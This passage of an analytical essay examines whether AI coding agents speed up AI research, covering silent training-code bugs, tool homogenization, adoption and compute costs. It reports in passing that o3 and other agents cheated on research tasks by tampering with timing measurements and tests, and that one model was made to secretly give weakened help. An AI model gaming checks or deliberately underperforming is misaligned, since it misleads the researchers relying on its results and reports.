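| 10 and 90 | 210/100 = 2.10 | 2.50 | 19% |

In the bottom row, each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. This error doesn't always show up in the reported loss. If both batches had an average loss of 2, the program would correctly report 2 while giving the tokens the wrong weights in the gradient.

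According to Daniel and Michael, in *Bugs in LLM Training*, someone first identified the problem in 2021. In an undated thread, *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the averaging was wrong and was told that it followed naturally from using averaged losses. According to *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), from Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library of language models, general repairs began only in October 2024, after a user reported that losses differed between runs with accumulation on and off. The formula was at fault. One theory had blamed rounding, but Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, notes that researchers saw the same effect with more precise arithmetic. According to *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), the problem affected most training frameworks.

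In a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, a commenter argued that the old behaviour was a feature because it weighted every example equally, while the fix weights every token equally. That defence works only if each small batch holds a single example. With several examples in each, the old code weighted tokens equally within a small batch and then weighted the small batches equally, so the weighting depended on how much memory the researcher's GPU had, which hardly anyone would choose on purpose.

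Problems continued after the first repair. A user of Transformers version 4.46.1 reported in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?* that the loss was much larger with accumulation than without it. In May 2026, Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the number that the total loss is divided by. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now explains that the first token of a sequence has no prediction to score. Sequences of 7 and 10 tokens therefore contain 15 predictions, and dividing by 17 makes the loss 12% too low. With sequences of 1,000 tokens, the error would be 0.1%.

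### Why the faults lasted

In all three cases, the code ran, the loss fell and the model was usable but probably a little worse than it should have been. Neural networks can learn from somewhat inaccurate gradients, so training can work despite errors, which makes bugs hard to find. *the quest for prng* quotes Karpathy's remark that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse".

People found these faults by comparing things that should have matched, such as two formulas, two workers' random numbers or two training runs. They had few other ways to check, because nobody knows in advance what loss a new model should reach.

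Frameworks contain many more hidden conditions. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, found 3,084 assumptions that programmers had written into the code comments of nine frameworks. Most are probably harmless. One harmful assumption was that TensorFlow could copy any data between devices, which is false for some kinds of data. Users who didn't know about this assumption ran into failures, and one of the resulting reports involved 17 people and took more than nine months to close.

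Even so, algorithmic efficiency rose severalfold a year while researchers were using frameworks with these faults. Faults that make everyone's results slightly worse evidently don't stop a field from advancing, and few researchers would have gone back to deriving gradients by hand to avoid them. If AI-written code had similar faults at a similar rate, that alone would be a weak reason to expect little from coding agents.

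### Faults that belong to one project

Faults in AI-written research code may differ from framework faults because fewer people are in a position to notice them. Suppose each project that uses a piece of faulty code has a 1% chance of discovering the fault. If 1,000 projects share the code, about ten should discover it, and a single report can lead to a fix for everyone. If an agent wrote the code for one project, there is a 99% chance that nobody discovers the fault.

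A fix to a shared library doesn't help people who never upgrade, and it doesn't correct published results. According to the Hacker News discussion, the gradient accumulation fix in Transformers had to go into each model separately because the library keeps a copy of similar code for each one. But somebody knew where all the copies were, which isn't true of scripts on thousands of private computers.

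A fault in one script can also distort a comparison more than a framework fault can. If a framework averages losses wrongly, it usually does so for both the old method and the new one, so the better method may still win. (The Adam fault was an exception because it handicapped Adam but not simpler optimizers.) When an agent makes a mistake in new code for the new method, the mistake helps or hurts only that method.

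The mistakes may still have a common cause. Language models are trained on public code, including code with the NumPy fault, and many researchers use the same few models. The same mistake could therefore appear in thousands of separate scripts, with no shared library where one fix would correct them all. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Agents that work towards a score add another problem, because they keep whatever raises it. Suppose an agent tries 100 ideas, of which five work, and 5% of the other 95 scripts contain a fault that inflates the score. The agent will report about ten successes, and half of them will be false. It will also discard ideas whose scripts contain faults that lower the score, and some of those ideas may be good. A framework's faults aren't selected this way, so they are less likely to look like discoveries.

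### What is known about AI-written research code

The evidence on error rates is thin. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* that 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors, while others ran but gave flawed or misleading results. The failed experiments are less worrying because a researcher can see that they crashed. The system was also an early one, and current agents crash much less.

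METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research engineering tasks, for example by interfering with how a program's speed was measured. The weak-to-strong agents also cheated on some of their tests in 2026. In both cases, the people who caught the cheating were researchers studying agents, so they had a reason to look. The two rejected conference papers had the more ordinary problem of overstating negative results.

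Passing automatic tests is not enough to make code acceptable either. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to feedback. Some of the objections were about style and quality, which matter less in a script that a researcher will use for a week, but a test that misses a wrong calculation matters just as much in such a script.

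None of this shows that agents make more silent faults than people do. People wrote the six faulty programs out of ten that OpenAI described, and those programs were popular enough that many others relied on them. In a fair comparison, people and agents would program the same 50 experiments, and experts who didn't know who wrote each script would search for faults that change the result. Until someone does this, there is better evidence for a difference in who reads the code. OpenAI wrote that it found most of the bugs it described by going over the code several times, and that even experienced researchers underestimate how many passes this takes. A researcher who lets an agent write the code and never opens the file can't find bugs this way.

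### AI as a checker

Agents can also read code repeatedly without getting bored. Many of the faults described here would have been easy to catch. An agent could print the random numbers from each worker, compare a training step with and without accumulation, or confirm that large errors still produce gradients. Each check takes a few lines of code and seconds of computing, and researchers skipped them mainly because they had no reason to suspect a problem.

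There are some signs that this is starting to happen. Claude Opus 4.7 is listed as a co-author of the May 2026 correction to Transformers, which also added automatic tests for the corrected count. This is evidence that AI helped with the repair, but not that it discovered the fault.

A stronger check is to have a second agent write the experiment from a description, without seeing the first version, and compare the results. Few researchers had time to do this when programming an experiment took a week. The check works better when the two agents make different mistakes. If a particular fault appears in 10% of scripts and the agents are independent, both will have it 1% of the time. If the second agent repeats the first one's mistake half the time, both will have it 5% of the time, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the code is correct. Using models from different companies should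 help, but they were trained on much of the same public code.

Rewriting also can't catch a mistake in the description. If the description says "clip the error", two agents could easily both read that the natural way and write the same wrong gradient. The Adam fault would have been even harder to catch, because the code did what it was meant to do and the mistake was believing that two formulas were equivalent.

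### Does checking cancel the saving?

A threefold speedup in coding saves 10.7 hours for the researcher who codes for 16 hours of a 40-hour week. If reading the code carefully once takes a third as long as writing it would have, that uses up half of the saving, and her week's work becomes 1.15 times as fast instead of 1.36. Two readings use up all of the saving, and three make her slower than without the tool.

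That overstates the burden, because she would have had to check her own code too, and the tool is responsible only for the extra checking. Some extra checking is probably unavoidable, since she knows code better when she has written it herself. At companies, where somebody else has to approve each change, the time to review and merge a pull request rose by about half after agents arrived.

She could instead check less and accept some bad results. If a missed fault wastes 40 hours of her work, the tool still saves time on average as long as it adds fewer than about one such fault every four weeks (10.7/40 = 27% a week). But this estimate counts only her own hours. A fault can also waste time on scarce chips, and if she publishes the result, other people may spend months trying to build on it.

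The trials that timed programmers with and without AI counted whatever checking the programmers chose to do. They didn't count the time lost later to faults that everyone missed, so they could overstate how much time AI saves in research, where such faults are common and hard to see.

For most exploratory scripts, checking the code probably takes less time than the agent saves, since a wrong answer does little harm and a promising one will get another look. Before a large training run or a publication, a careful researcher might reasonably use all the time saved to check that the result is real.

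## Do AI coding assistants narrow the range of ideas and tools that researchers try?

A tool can give correct results and still influence which ideas people try. Frameworks made unfamiliar network designs easier to program, but familiar designs still ran much faster, which gave researchers a reason to stay with them. AI coding assistants could also narrow or widen the range of ideas researchers try. Steering everyone towards the same popular tools would cause *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of methods, tools or topics that researchers use. But researchers might try more unusual ideas if assistants can write whatever code those ideas need.

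### Ideas that suit the machine

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning. By 1989, researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks, the main ingredients of AlexNet. But their processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, and it took decades for most of the field to accept neural networks as a promising direction. That changed when researchers began using GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

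A *software lottery* is the same effect in programming tools. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, two languages that handle logical rules well. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people working on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker thinks the convenience of LISP and Prolog helped keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

It is hard to prove that an idea failed for this reason, because we would need to know how it would have done with tools that nobody built. Neural networks are a convincing case because the right chips eventually became available. When an idea still lacks suitable chips, it is hard to tell whether the hardware is holding it back or the idea itself is bad.

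### The penalty for an unusual design

Capsule networks may be one of the ideas that existing tools are still holding back. They were designed to help image recognition cope better with rotated objects and with how parts fit together into a whole. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that the unusual calculations in these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Frameworks get their speed on such chips from a small set of kernels that experts have tuned for common operations, and none of these kernels suited the calculations in capsule networks.

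Software that generates new kernels automatically was unreliable. In a test on an ordinary convolution, the code was still about eight times too slow after an hour of searching. The easiest and fastest solution was to rearrange the capsule calculation into operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had, which meant copying and moving about a hundred times as much data as necessary. In their abstract, Barham and Isard praise their colleagues' work on speeding up five-year-old benchmarks, but say this work was gradually making new ideas harder to explore.

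The penalty was sometimes easier to reduce. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project, used one of these automatic generators on parts of a capsule network and made training 2.2 times faster.

Changing chips can also be difficult. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) took more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks, including the most popular functions and a random sample of the rest. They ran the frameworks' own tests of these functions on a GPU and a TPU.

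| Framework | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU | Working functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

JAX did well on the TPU because Google designed it with TPUs in mind. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. A convolution took 1.5 times as long, and one sorting function about 6,000 times. A researcher might therefore lose little speed by moving an ordinary image network to the TPU, but would probably give up on moving a design that sorts numbers at every step.

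The slowdown in real training is probably smaller than the tests suggest. The tests were very short, so preparing the program and moving data took up a large share of the measured time, and the framework versions are now several years old. Popular functions failed about as often as rare ones, so the problems affected anyone using an unusual combination of framework and chip, even for ordinary work.

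An average speedup can hide these effects. Suppose a standard idea has a 5% chance of working, an unusual one has a 10% chance, and each takes ten days to test. In 100 days, a researcher can expect one success from unusual ideas or half a success from standard ones. A new framework then cuts the test time to four days for standard ideas but leaves it at ten for unusual ones. She can now expect 1.25 successes from standard ideas, so she switches to them. The framework made standard work 2.5 times as fast, but her expected successes rise by only 25%. If everyone else switches too, they will often duplicate each other's work, and the field may gain less than that.

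### What assistants choose by default

If a researcher asks for a script without naming a library, the model has to pick one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The reference solutions to 305 of these tasks didn't use NumPy, but the models used it in answers to 192 of those 305. The models used pandas, a well-established library for tables of data, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer library that does much the same.

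This is only moderate evidence of a harmful habit. A task can have several good solutions, so using a library that the reference solution doesn't use isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, although other wordings gave similar results. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues see as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34.

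The results for programming languages are more worrying. The researchers asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects that suit Python badly, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever chose Rust, a fast language that protects against memory errors. When the researchers separately asked which language would be best, the top recommendation matched the model's usual choice in only 7 of the 40 cases. Asking for a recommendation first, then for code in that language, might therefore avoid some of the problem.

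For a deep learning project, six of the eight models mostly chose TensorFlow, one chose PyTorch and one chose Keras, a simpler interface for building networks. JAX does not appear in any model's results. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and they wrote this code without an existing project to fit into.

Agents working in real projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. But only 1.3% of the pull requests added a library that the project did not already list, so most of the variety probably came from the people who set up the projects. An agent working in a laboratory's existing JAX project is likely to keep using JAX, but research also involves many new scripts and small projects, where the model's default choices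 matter more.

Models also tend to favour their own providers' products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) set 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or running a language model, for which several companies sell a suitable service. They tested ten models that each had ties to one of those companies and three that had none. They then measured how much more often each of the ten chose its affiliated company's services than the three did.

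When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, choosing Google 18.8 percentage points more often than unaffiliated models did. That gap rose to 39.2 points when the models built ten-file projects as agents. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, it also used Google about 90% of the time in later files that did unrelated jobs.

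Catal and colleagues measured what the models chose, not why, so their results don't show that any company built in the preference on purpose. Listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced the preference in some models and increased it in others. If a research script uses a language model to grade answers, an agent's unnoticed choice of grader could change the study's result.

Asking for an unusual tool by name doesn't fully solve the problem, because assistants may write worse code for it. In *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention*, Ahmed and Deshpande (2026) had three coding assistants build the same program in ten frameworks for multi-agent systems, for a total of 180 attempts. The program worked in 72% of attempts with Agno, 28% with LangChain and 15% with DSPy. When they multiplied each success rate by a measure of how closely the code resembled a human-written version,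 Agno scored 0.55 and DSPy 0.07.

DSPy did badly for more than one reason. Ahmed and Deshpande blame its novel concepts, which are rare in training data. But DSPy also lacked built-in support for a protocol the program needed, and even the human-written DSPy version took 88 lines, against 54 for Agno. Agno is newer than both DSPy and LangChain, but its documentation consistently shows the same way of doing things. So a new tool can do well with assistants if its developers document it consistently.

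Using an awkward tool may also take little extra time. If every attempt with a given tool has the same chance of success, a researcher needs an average of 1.4 attempts with Agno and 6.7 with DSPy. At an hour per attempt, DSPy takes about five more hours, which hardly matters in a month-long project. The failures would matter more if they were silent and the researcher didn't catch them.

### Does popular code lead to more popular code?

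Twist and colleagues warn that these preferences could reinforce themselves. Popular libraries appear more often in the public code that models train on, so models use them more. People then publish the code that models write, and later models train on it.

Nobody seems to have observed this proposed loop from start to finish. There is good evidence that models favour popular tools, and Daniotti and colleagues' estimate suggests that a lot of AI-written code becomes public. But we lack evidence that training on AI-written code makes later models favour the same libraries more strongly.

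The loop would increase a library's lead only if models exaggerate its popularity. Suppose people use a library in 60% of the cases where they could, and AI writes 30% of new code. If models also choose it 60% of the time, its share stays at 60%. If they choose it 80% of the time, its share of new code rises to 66% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80%), and a new model that exaggerates this figure would raise it further.

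Models seem to amplify Python's existing popularity. They used Python for 90% to 97% of benchmark tasks that didn't specify a language. Twist and colleagues think this is more than Python's share of public code would explain, and suspect that AI companies favour Python when they choose training data or fine-tune their models. If so, companies could also weaken the loop by making different choices.

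Even a model that copied human habits perfectly could slow the spread of a new tool, though it wouldn't necessarily keep the tool out for good. Its training data would contain nothing about a library released afterward, so it would suggest an older one unless someone gave it the new library's documentation.

### Topics and ideas

Researchers who use the same libraries can still study very different questions, so variety in topics has to be measured separately. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't. But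 AI use was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists.

The study provides little evidence about coding assistants. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and come from physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. Language models couldn't write useful code for most of that period, and computer science is not among the fields. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who use it and those who don't. People who work on popular topics with plenty of data may find AI more useful.

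AI can also draw attention to neglected topics. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied the effect of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. After it appeared, basic research on proteins with no previous structural information rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

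These findings are compatible because an AI method that needs a lot of data favours subjects that already have it, while AlphaFold supplied information that neglected proteins lacked. A coding agent would resemble AlphaFold if it wrote the missing software for a neglected idea, but it could have the opposite effect if researchers also let it choose which ideas to try.

Evidence on research ideas that models propose themselves is limited. One sign of narrowing is that the weak-to-strong agents crowded into a few approaches. Crowding can waste much of the benefit of having many agents. If one of 20 equally promising directions is right, nine agents that each try a different one have a 45% chance of covering it. If they crowd into three directions, the chance falls to 15%. Once someone notices the problem, assigning each agent a starting direction takes little effort.

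### Making unusual choices cheaper

Hooker says that the way to avoid future hardware lotteries is to make it cheaper and quicker to explore different combinations of hardware, software and algorithms. Coding agents could help with the software. If a researcher has a new operation that runs correctly but slowly, an agent could write a kernel for it, check that the output matches the slow version's within a small tolerance, time it and try again. The comparison tests correctness and the running time serves as a score, and agents have used this kind of feedback well.

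AlphaEvolve's faster kernels show that the approach can work, but the best-known one performs matrix multiplication, one of the most standard operations. The student project on capsule networks is closer to the problem Barham and Isard described, but it used an earlier kind of automatic generator.

Agents could also fill gaps in support for less common chips. In tests by Mince and colleagues, the most common reason for failure was that nobody had written the operation for the chip or the kind of input being tested, which accounted for more than 60% of the failures in TensorFlow and JAX. Someone with a few spare days might now have an agent write the missing operations instead of giving up on the chip.

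Moving projects between languages is also getting easier. In July 2026, AI reportedly ported 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, far faster than a team could by hand. If a port takes days instead of years, an early choice of language or framework is easier to reverse. A laboratory could start in PyTorch because its agents work well with it, then move to JAX if it gets access to TPUs.

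Ports are easier to check than most research because the old and new programs should do the same thing. The Bun port also replaced a less common language with a more common one. Easier porting helps projects leave both popular and unusual tools, so it could reduce variety if most projects move to the popular ones.

Agents could reverse the framework's effect in the earlier example if they cut the time for a standard idea from four days to three and for an unusual one from ten to five. In 100 days, the researcher could then expect 1.67 successes from standard ideas or 2 from unusual ones, so she would go back to unusual ones. Unusual ideas are twice as likely to work, so they are worth trying whenever they take less than twice as long. Agents can therefore encourage more unusual work even if they are worse at it than at standard work.

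Agents will probably help least with the rarest tools. A chip that few people use has little public code for models to learn from, and its manufacturer may keep important details secret. If researchers need a chip that doesn't exist yet, agents can't quickly provide it. In 2020, Hooker put the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million and the development time at two to three years.

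### Evidence that could decide between them

There is more direct evidence for narrowing than for widening. Several studies have measured assistants' preferences, while the case for widening relies on a few examples. But the studies mostly show what models do when people leave the choice to them. A researcher who already has an unusual idea and knows which tools it needs could gain more from an agent than a researcher doing routine work would.

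Mince and colleagues found that 28 of 63 PyTorch functions failed at least partly on a TPU. Researchers could give an agent a day to repair each one, then count how many worked and measure how fast they ran. If most ran at a reasonable speed, that would be good evidence that agents reduce the penalty for leaving the usual combination of framework and chip. A similar trial could time people programming standard and unusual network designs, with and without agents, to see which kind of work agents speed up more.

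Researchers may still choose standard ideas when unusual ones become easier to try, so their choices also need to be measured. A study could compare groups that adopted coding agents early with similar groups that adopted them later, and count the different architectures, frameworks and chips in each group's experiments. It should include abandoned projects, because published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed.

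The count should include both the total number of different ideas and the number per 100 experiments. Suppose a group used to run 100 experiments a year on 40 different ideas and now runs 300 on 90. The group is trying more than twice as many ideas, but the number per 100 experiments has fallen from 40 to 30, which on its own would look like homogenization.

Testing whether popular code and training data reinforce each other would require a different experiment. A company could train two small models on the same public code, but remove as much AI-written code as it could identify from one model's data. If the other model favoured popular libraries more strongly, that would provide the missing direct evidence that training on AI-written code strengthens this preference.

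## How do the spread, cost and ownership of AI coding tools differ from those of frameworks?

PyTorch took two or three years to reach most machine learning papers, cost nothing to use, and worked the same for a student as for OpenAI. Coding agents became routine at leading laboratories in about a year. They occupy chips whenever they run, and some people get the best ones well before others. These differences affect how soon a speedup would show up in the field's progress, how much of it would remain after paying for the agents, and who would benefit.

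### From release to routine use

The PyTorch Foundation dates PyTorch's launch to 2017. The best record of its spread is The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, by Horace He, a Cornell student who had interned on a PyTorch team. He searched conference papers for mentions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. His main comparison left out papers that mentioned both frameworks, and papers with authors at Google or Facebook, the companies that made them.

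| Conference | PyTorch and TensorFlow papers, 2018 | PyTorch and TensorFlow papers, 2019 | PyTorch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (images) | 82 and 116 | 280 and 125 | 41% → 69% |
| NAACL (language) | 12 and 34 | 66 and 21 | 26% → 76% |
| ACL (language) | 26 and 34 | 103 and 33 | 43% → 76% |
| ICLR (general) | 24 and 54 | 70 and 53 | 31% → 57% |
| ICML (general) | 23 and 40 | 69 and 53 | 37% → 57% |
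| All five | 167 and 278 | 588 and 285 | 38% → 67% |

PyTorch also trailed TensorFlow at NeurIPS in 2018 but led by 166 papers to 74 a year later, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*.

These researchers were switching between two frameworks that both computed gradients, so the counts don't show how long a new kind of tool takes to spread. Automatic differentiation took decades to become widely used. Companies were slow even to switch frameworks, because they often needed models to run on phones or without Python, and TensorFlow was better at that. A coding agent can work on a laboratory's existing code in its existing framework, so it faces fewer obstacles to adoption.

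In January 2020, OpenAI announced that it was standardizing on PyTorch, after many of its teams had switched. It said the switch had cut its iteration time on generative modelling ideas "from weeks to days" (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI didn't explain how it measured this, but it had less reason to exaggerate about PyTorch than about its own products. Taken literally, a change of framework made one kind of research several times faster, as large a gain as AI companies' staff now report from agents. Yet the field's measured progress shows no clear jump from PyTorch. Similar claims about agents could therefore be sincere and still be weak evidence about the pace of the whole field.

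OpenAI's staff adopted its coding agent, Codex, within months. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average employee used Codex for less than 10% of their AI output through August 2025. By December, the average engineer used it for most of theirs, and lawyers and recruiters followed around April 2026. The Next Web reports that the share of employees using Codex rose from about 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%, and notes that all these statistics come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Anthropic reports that staff it surveyed in August 2025 said they already used Claude in 60% of their work.

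User counts measure the adoption of frameworks better than the adoption of agents. Someone who writes a model in PyTorch gets most of what PyTorch offers, but one person may ask an agent a few questions a day while another runs a dozen agents overnight. Median use among OpenAI's researchers rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, long after many of them had started using agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked, whereas until June they had run for less time than people worked.

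### Why the benefit may come later

People often have to reorganize their work before a new tool helps much. Measured productivity dips or stalls while they develop new methods and skills, which don't count as output, and rises later when those methods and skills increase output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose a team of ten adopts coding agents. For the first three months, two people only write automatic tests and set up safe places for agents to run code, while the other eight each produce 20% more. The team's output is 8 × 1.2 = 9.6, compared with 10 before. In the next three months, all ten produce 30% more than they did originally, and output rises to 13. Someone who studied only the first three months would conclude that agents had reduced output by 4%.

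Laboratories have begun to reorganize in this way. Anthropic built an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. At OpenAI, attendance has dropped at the regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

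People can explain away any disappointing result as the early dip in a J-curve, so the J-curve needs separate evidence. It predicts that people gain more the longer they have used a tool. The study of 802 developers at one software company fits this prediction, because most of the gain built up with use. But the models also improved during those months, so the study can't fully separate the effects of better tools from those of better habits. Frequent new models could also keep people adjusting, if the methods that suit one model don't suit the next.

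Fast adoption makes a jump in progress easier to see. The table uses the effort-doubling tool from the Jones model, in a field where efficiency would otherwise triple every year. It compares the whole field adopting the tool at once with a quarter of the field adopting it each year.

| Year | Growth if everyone adopts at once | Growth if a quarter adopts each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0× | 3.5× |
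| 2 | 3.4× | 3.6× |
| 3 | 3.1× | 3.5× |
| 4 | 3.0× | 3.5× |
| 5 | 3.0× | 3.1× |

After five years, efficiency is almost the same on both paths (485 and 476 times the starting level), but only the first path has a year that stands out. If agents had a large one-off benefit, it should therefore be easier to see than a framework's, unless the J-curve also spreads it over several years.

### Paying for every use

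Once a framework is written, supplying it to another user costs almost nothing, whereas an agent needs computing power for every line it reads or writes. The investor Tunguz contrasts AI users, who pay for each use, with a car plant, which buys its welding robots once and runs them at night to get more out of the purchase. The contrast holds for an AI company's customers, but a laboratory with its own chips is more like the car plant. It has already paid for the chips, so running an agent mainly means giving up an experiment they could have run instead.

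Figures published by OpenAI show that chips can move easily between uses. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for safety reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of those GPUs. A laboratory that can reassign chips this quickly would presumably also find a use for chips that its agents didn't need.

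For a simple example of the trade-off, take a researcher who has 500 chip-hours a week and 20 hours for programming. She needs five hours to program an experiment by hand. With an agent, she needs one hour of her own time and two agent-hours. Suppose an agent-hour costs as much as ten chip-hours, which would be right at $20 for an agent and $2 for a chip. (The agents in the weak-to-strong study used about $22 of computing an hour.)

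| Size of experiment | Experiments a week by hand | Experiments a week with the agent | Programming hours left over with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chip-hours | 4 (limited by her time) | 7.1 (limited by chips) | 12.9 |
| 125 chip-hours | 4 (limited by both) | 3.4 (limited by chips) | 16.6 |

The agent is clearly worthwhile for small experiments. She can run fewer of the larger ones, because each now uses 145 chip-hours in total. For those, the agent is worthwhile only if she uses the spare 16.6 hours to make each experiment at least 16% more useful, perhaps by planning it better. Adopting PyTorch never required researchers to run fewer experiments in exchange for spare time.

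The cost for a whole laboratory is probably still modest. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported in July that the share of research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the share, which can't have been above 1% at the start. To estimate the August share roughly, suppose OpenAI had 1,000 researchers whose agent use averaged $3,000 a day at public prices, since a few heavy users pull the average well above the median. That comes to $3 million a day. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If it does the same with the $50 billion or so it has committed for 2026, research gets about $68 million a day, and agents use about 4% of that. The headcount and the average are guesses, and public prices probably exceed what the computing costs OpenAI.

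With exponents of 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for experiment compute, a tool that makes researchers 1.36 times as productive raises research effort by 13%. The gain falls to 10% if the tool takes 4% of the chips away from experiments, and disappears if it takes about 19%. The hundredfold growth can't continue for long, since another 25-fold increase from 4% would use every research chip the company has.

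Agents don't seem to have crowded out experiments at OpenAI so far. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. Cunningham and colleagues list how companies divide research spending among experiments, agents and other inputs as one of the biggest unknowns in their model. Until companies publish that split, outsiders can't tell how close any lab is to the point where more agents stop helping.

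The price of a given level of ability is falling. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, its mid-range model Terra matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. But OpenAI's researchers haven't spent less. During internal tests of GPT-5.6, they generated more than twice as many tokens a day as they ever had with GPT-5.5.

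Cost also limits who can use agents heavily. At $600 a day, OpenAI's median researcher would use $138,000 worth of agent computing in a year of 230 working days. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the yearly total would come to $1.6 million. A university group can't match that for each of its students, even if it can buy access to the same model.

### Who gets the best tool

Facebook AI (2020) described PyTorch as "community-driven" and open source. When OpenAI adopted it, OpenAI gained the same tool as the Facebook researchers it competed with. OpenAI also planned to publish its own fast GPU routines for PyTorch, so other users could use some of its improvements.

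AI companies use their best models before anyone else can. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled part of the training of Luna, a smaller model, before both went on general release the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* quotes an OpenAI employee who said the job would have taken two staff researchers "maybe an extra two weeks". He added that Sol mostly adapted the settings from its own training, so it saved engineering work more than it produced a new idea. Willison (2026) noticed that agent spending at OpenAI rose from about $150 a day per researcher in July to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

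Companies and governments can also decide who gets a model after it leaves the laboratory. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only people the White House had approved could use that model at first. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would secretly give less effective help with building leading language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. Under such a policy, a researcher whose new training method failed couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or the model had given deliberately weakened help. Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for this research. He argued that a company worried about the pace of AI should let everyone else use its best model but not use it for its own frontier research.

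Private tools can speed up one laboratory much more than the field. Suppose five laboratories each do a fifth of the research. A free framework that raises everyone's research effort by 50% raises the total by 50%. If only one laboratory has the tool, the total rises by 10%, and the other four benefit only from what it publishes or what they can copy. The most advanced models could still improve faster, because a single laboratory can build the best one, so a measure that tracks the best model might show a speedup that most researchers never experience.

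Early access on its own gives a fairly small lead. If a new model raises research effort by 10% over the previous one and its maker has it for six weeks before anyone else, the maker gains 0.6 weeks of research, or about four days. Four such models a year would give a lead of about two and a half weeks. The lead would be much larger if each model were a bigger improvement or the maker never released its best ones.

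Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much a company gains by withholding its own. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If better agents raise research effort by 20% a year, someone using tools four months old has about 6% less research effort than someone with the newest (1.2^(1/3) ≈ 1.06). If agents double research effort every year, the gap is about 21%. Both figures are probably too low for a comparison with the leading laboratories, whose staff may be using unreleased models and have far more chips to run them on.

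## Has AI progress sped up since coding agents arrived?

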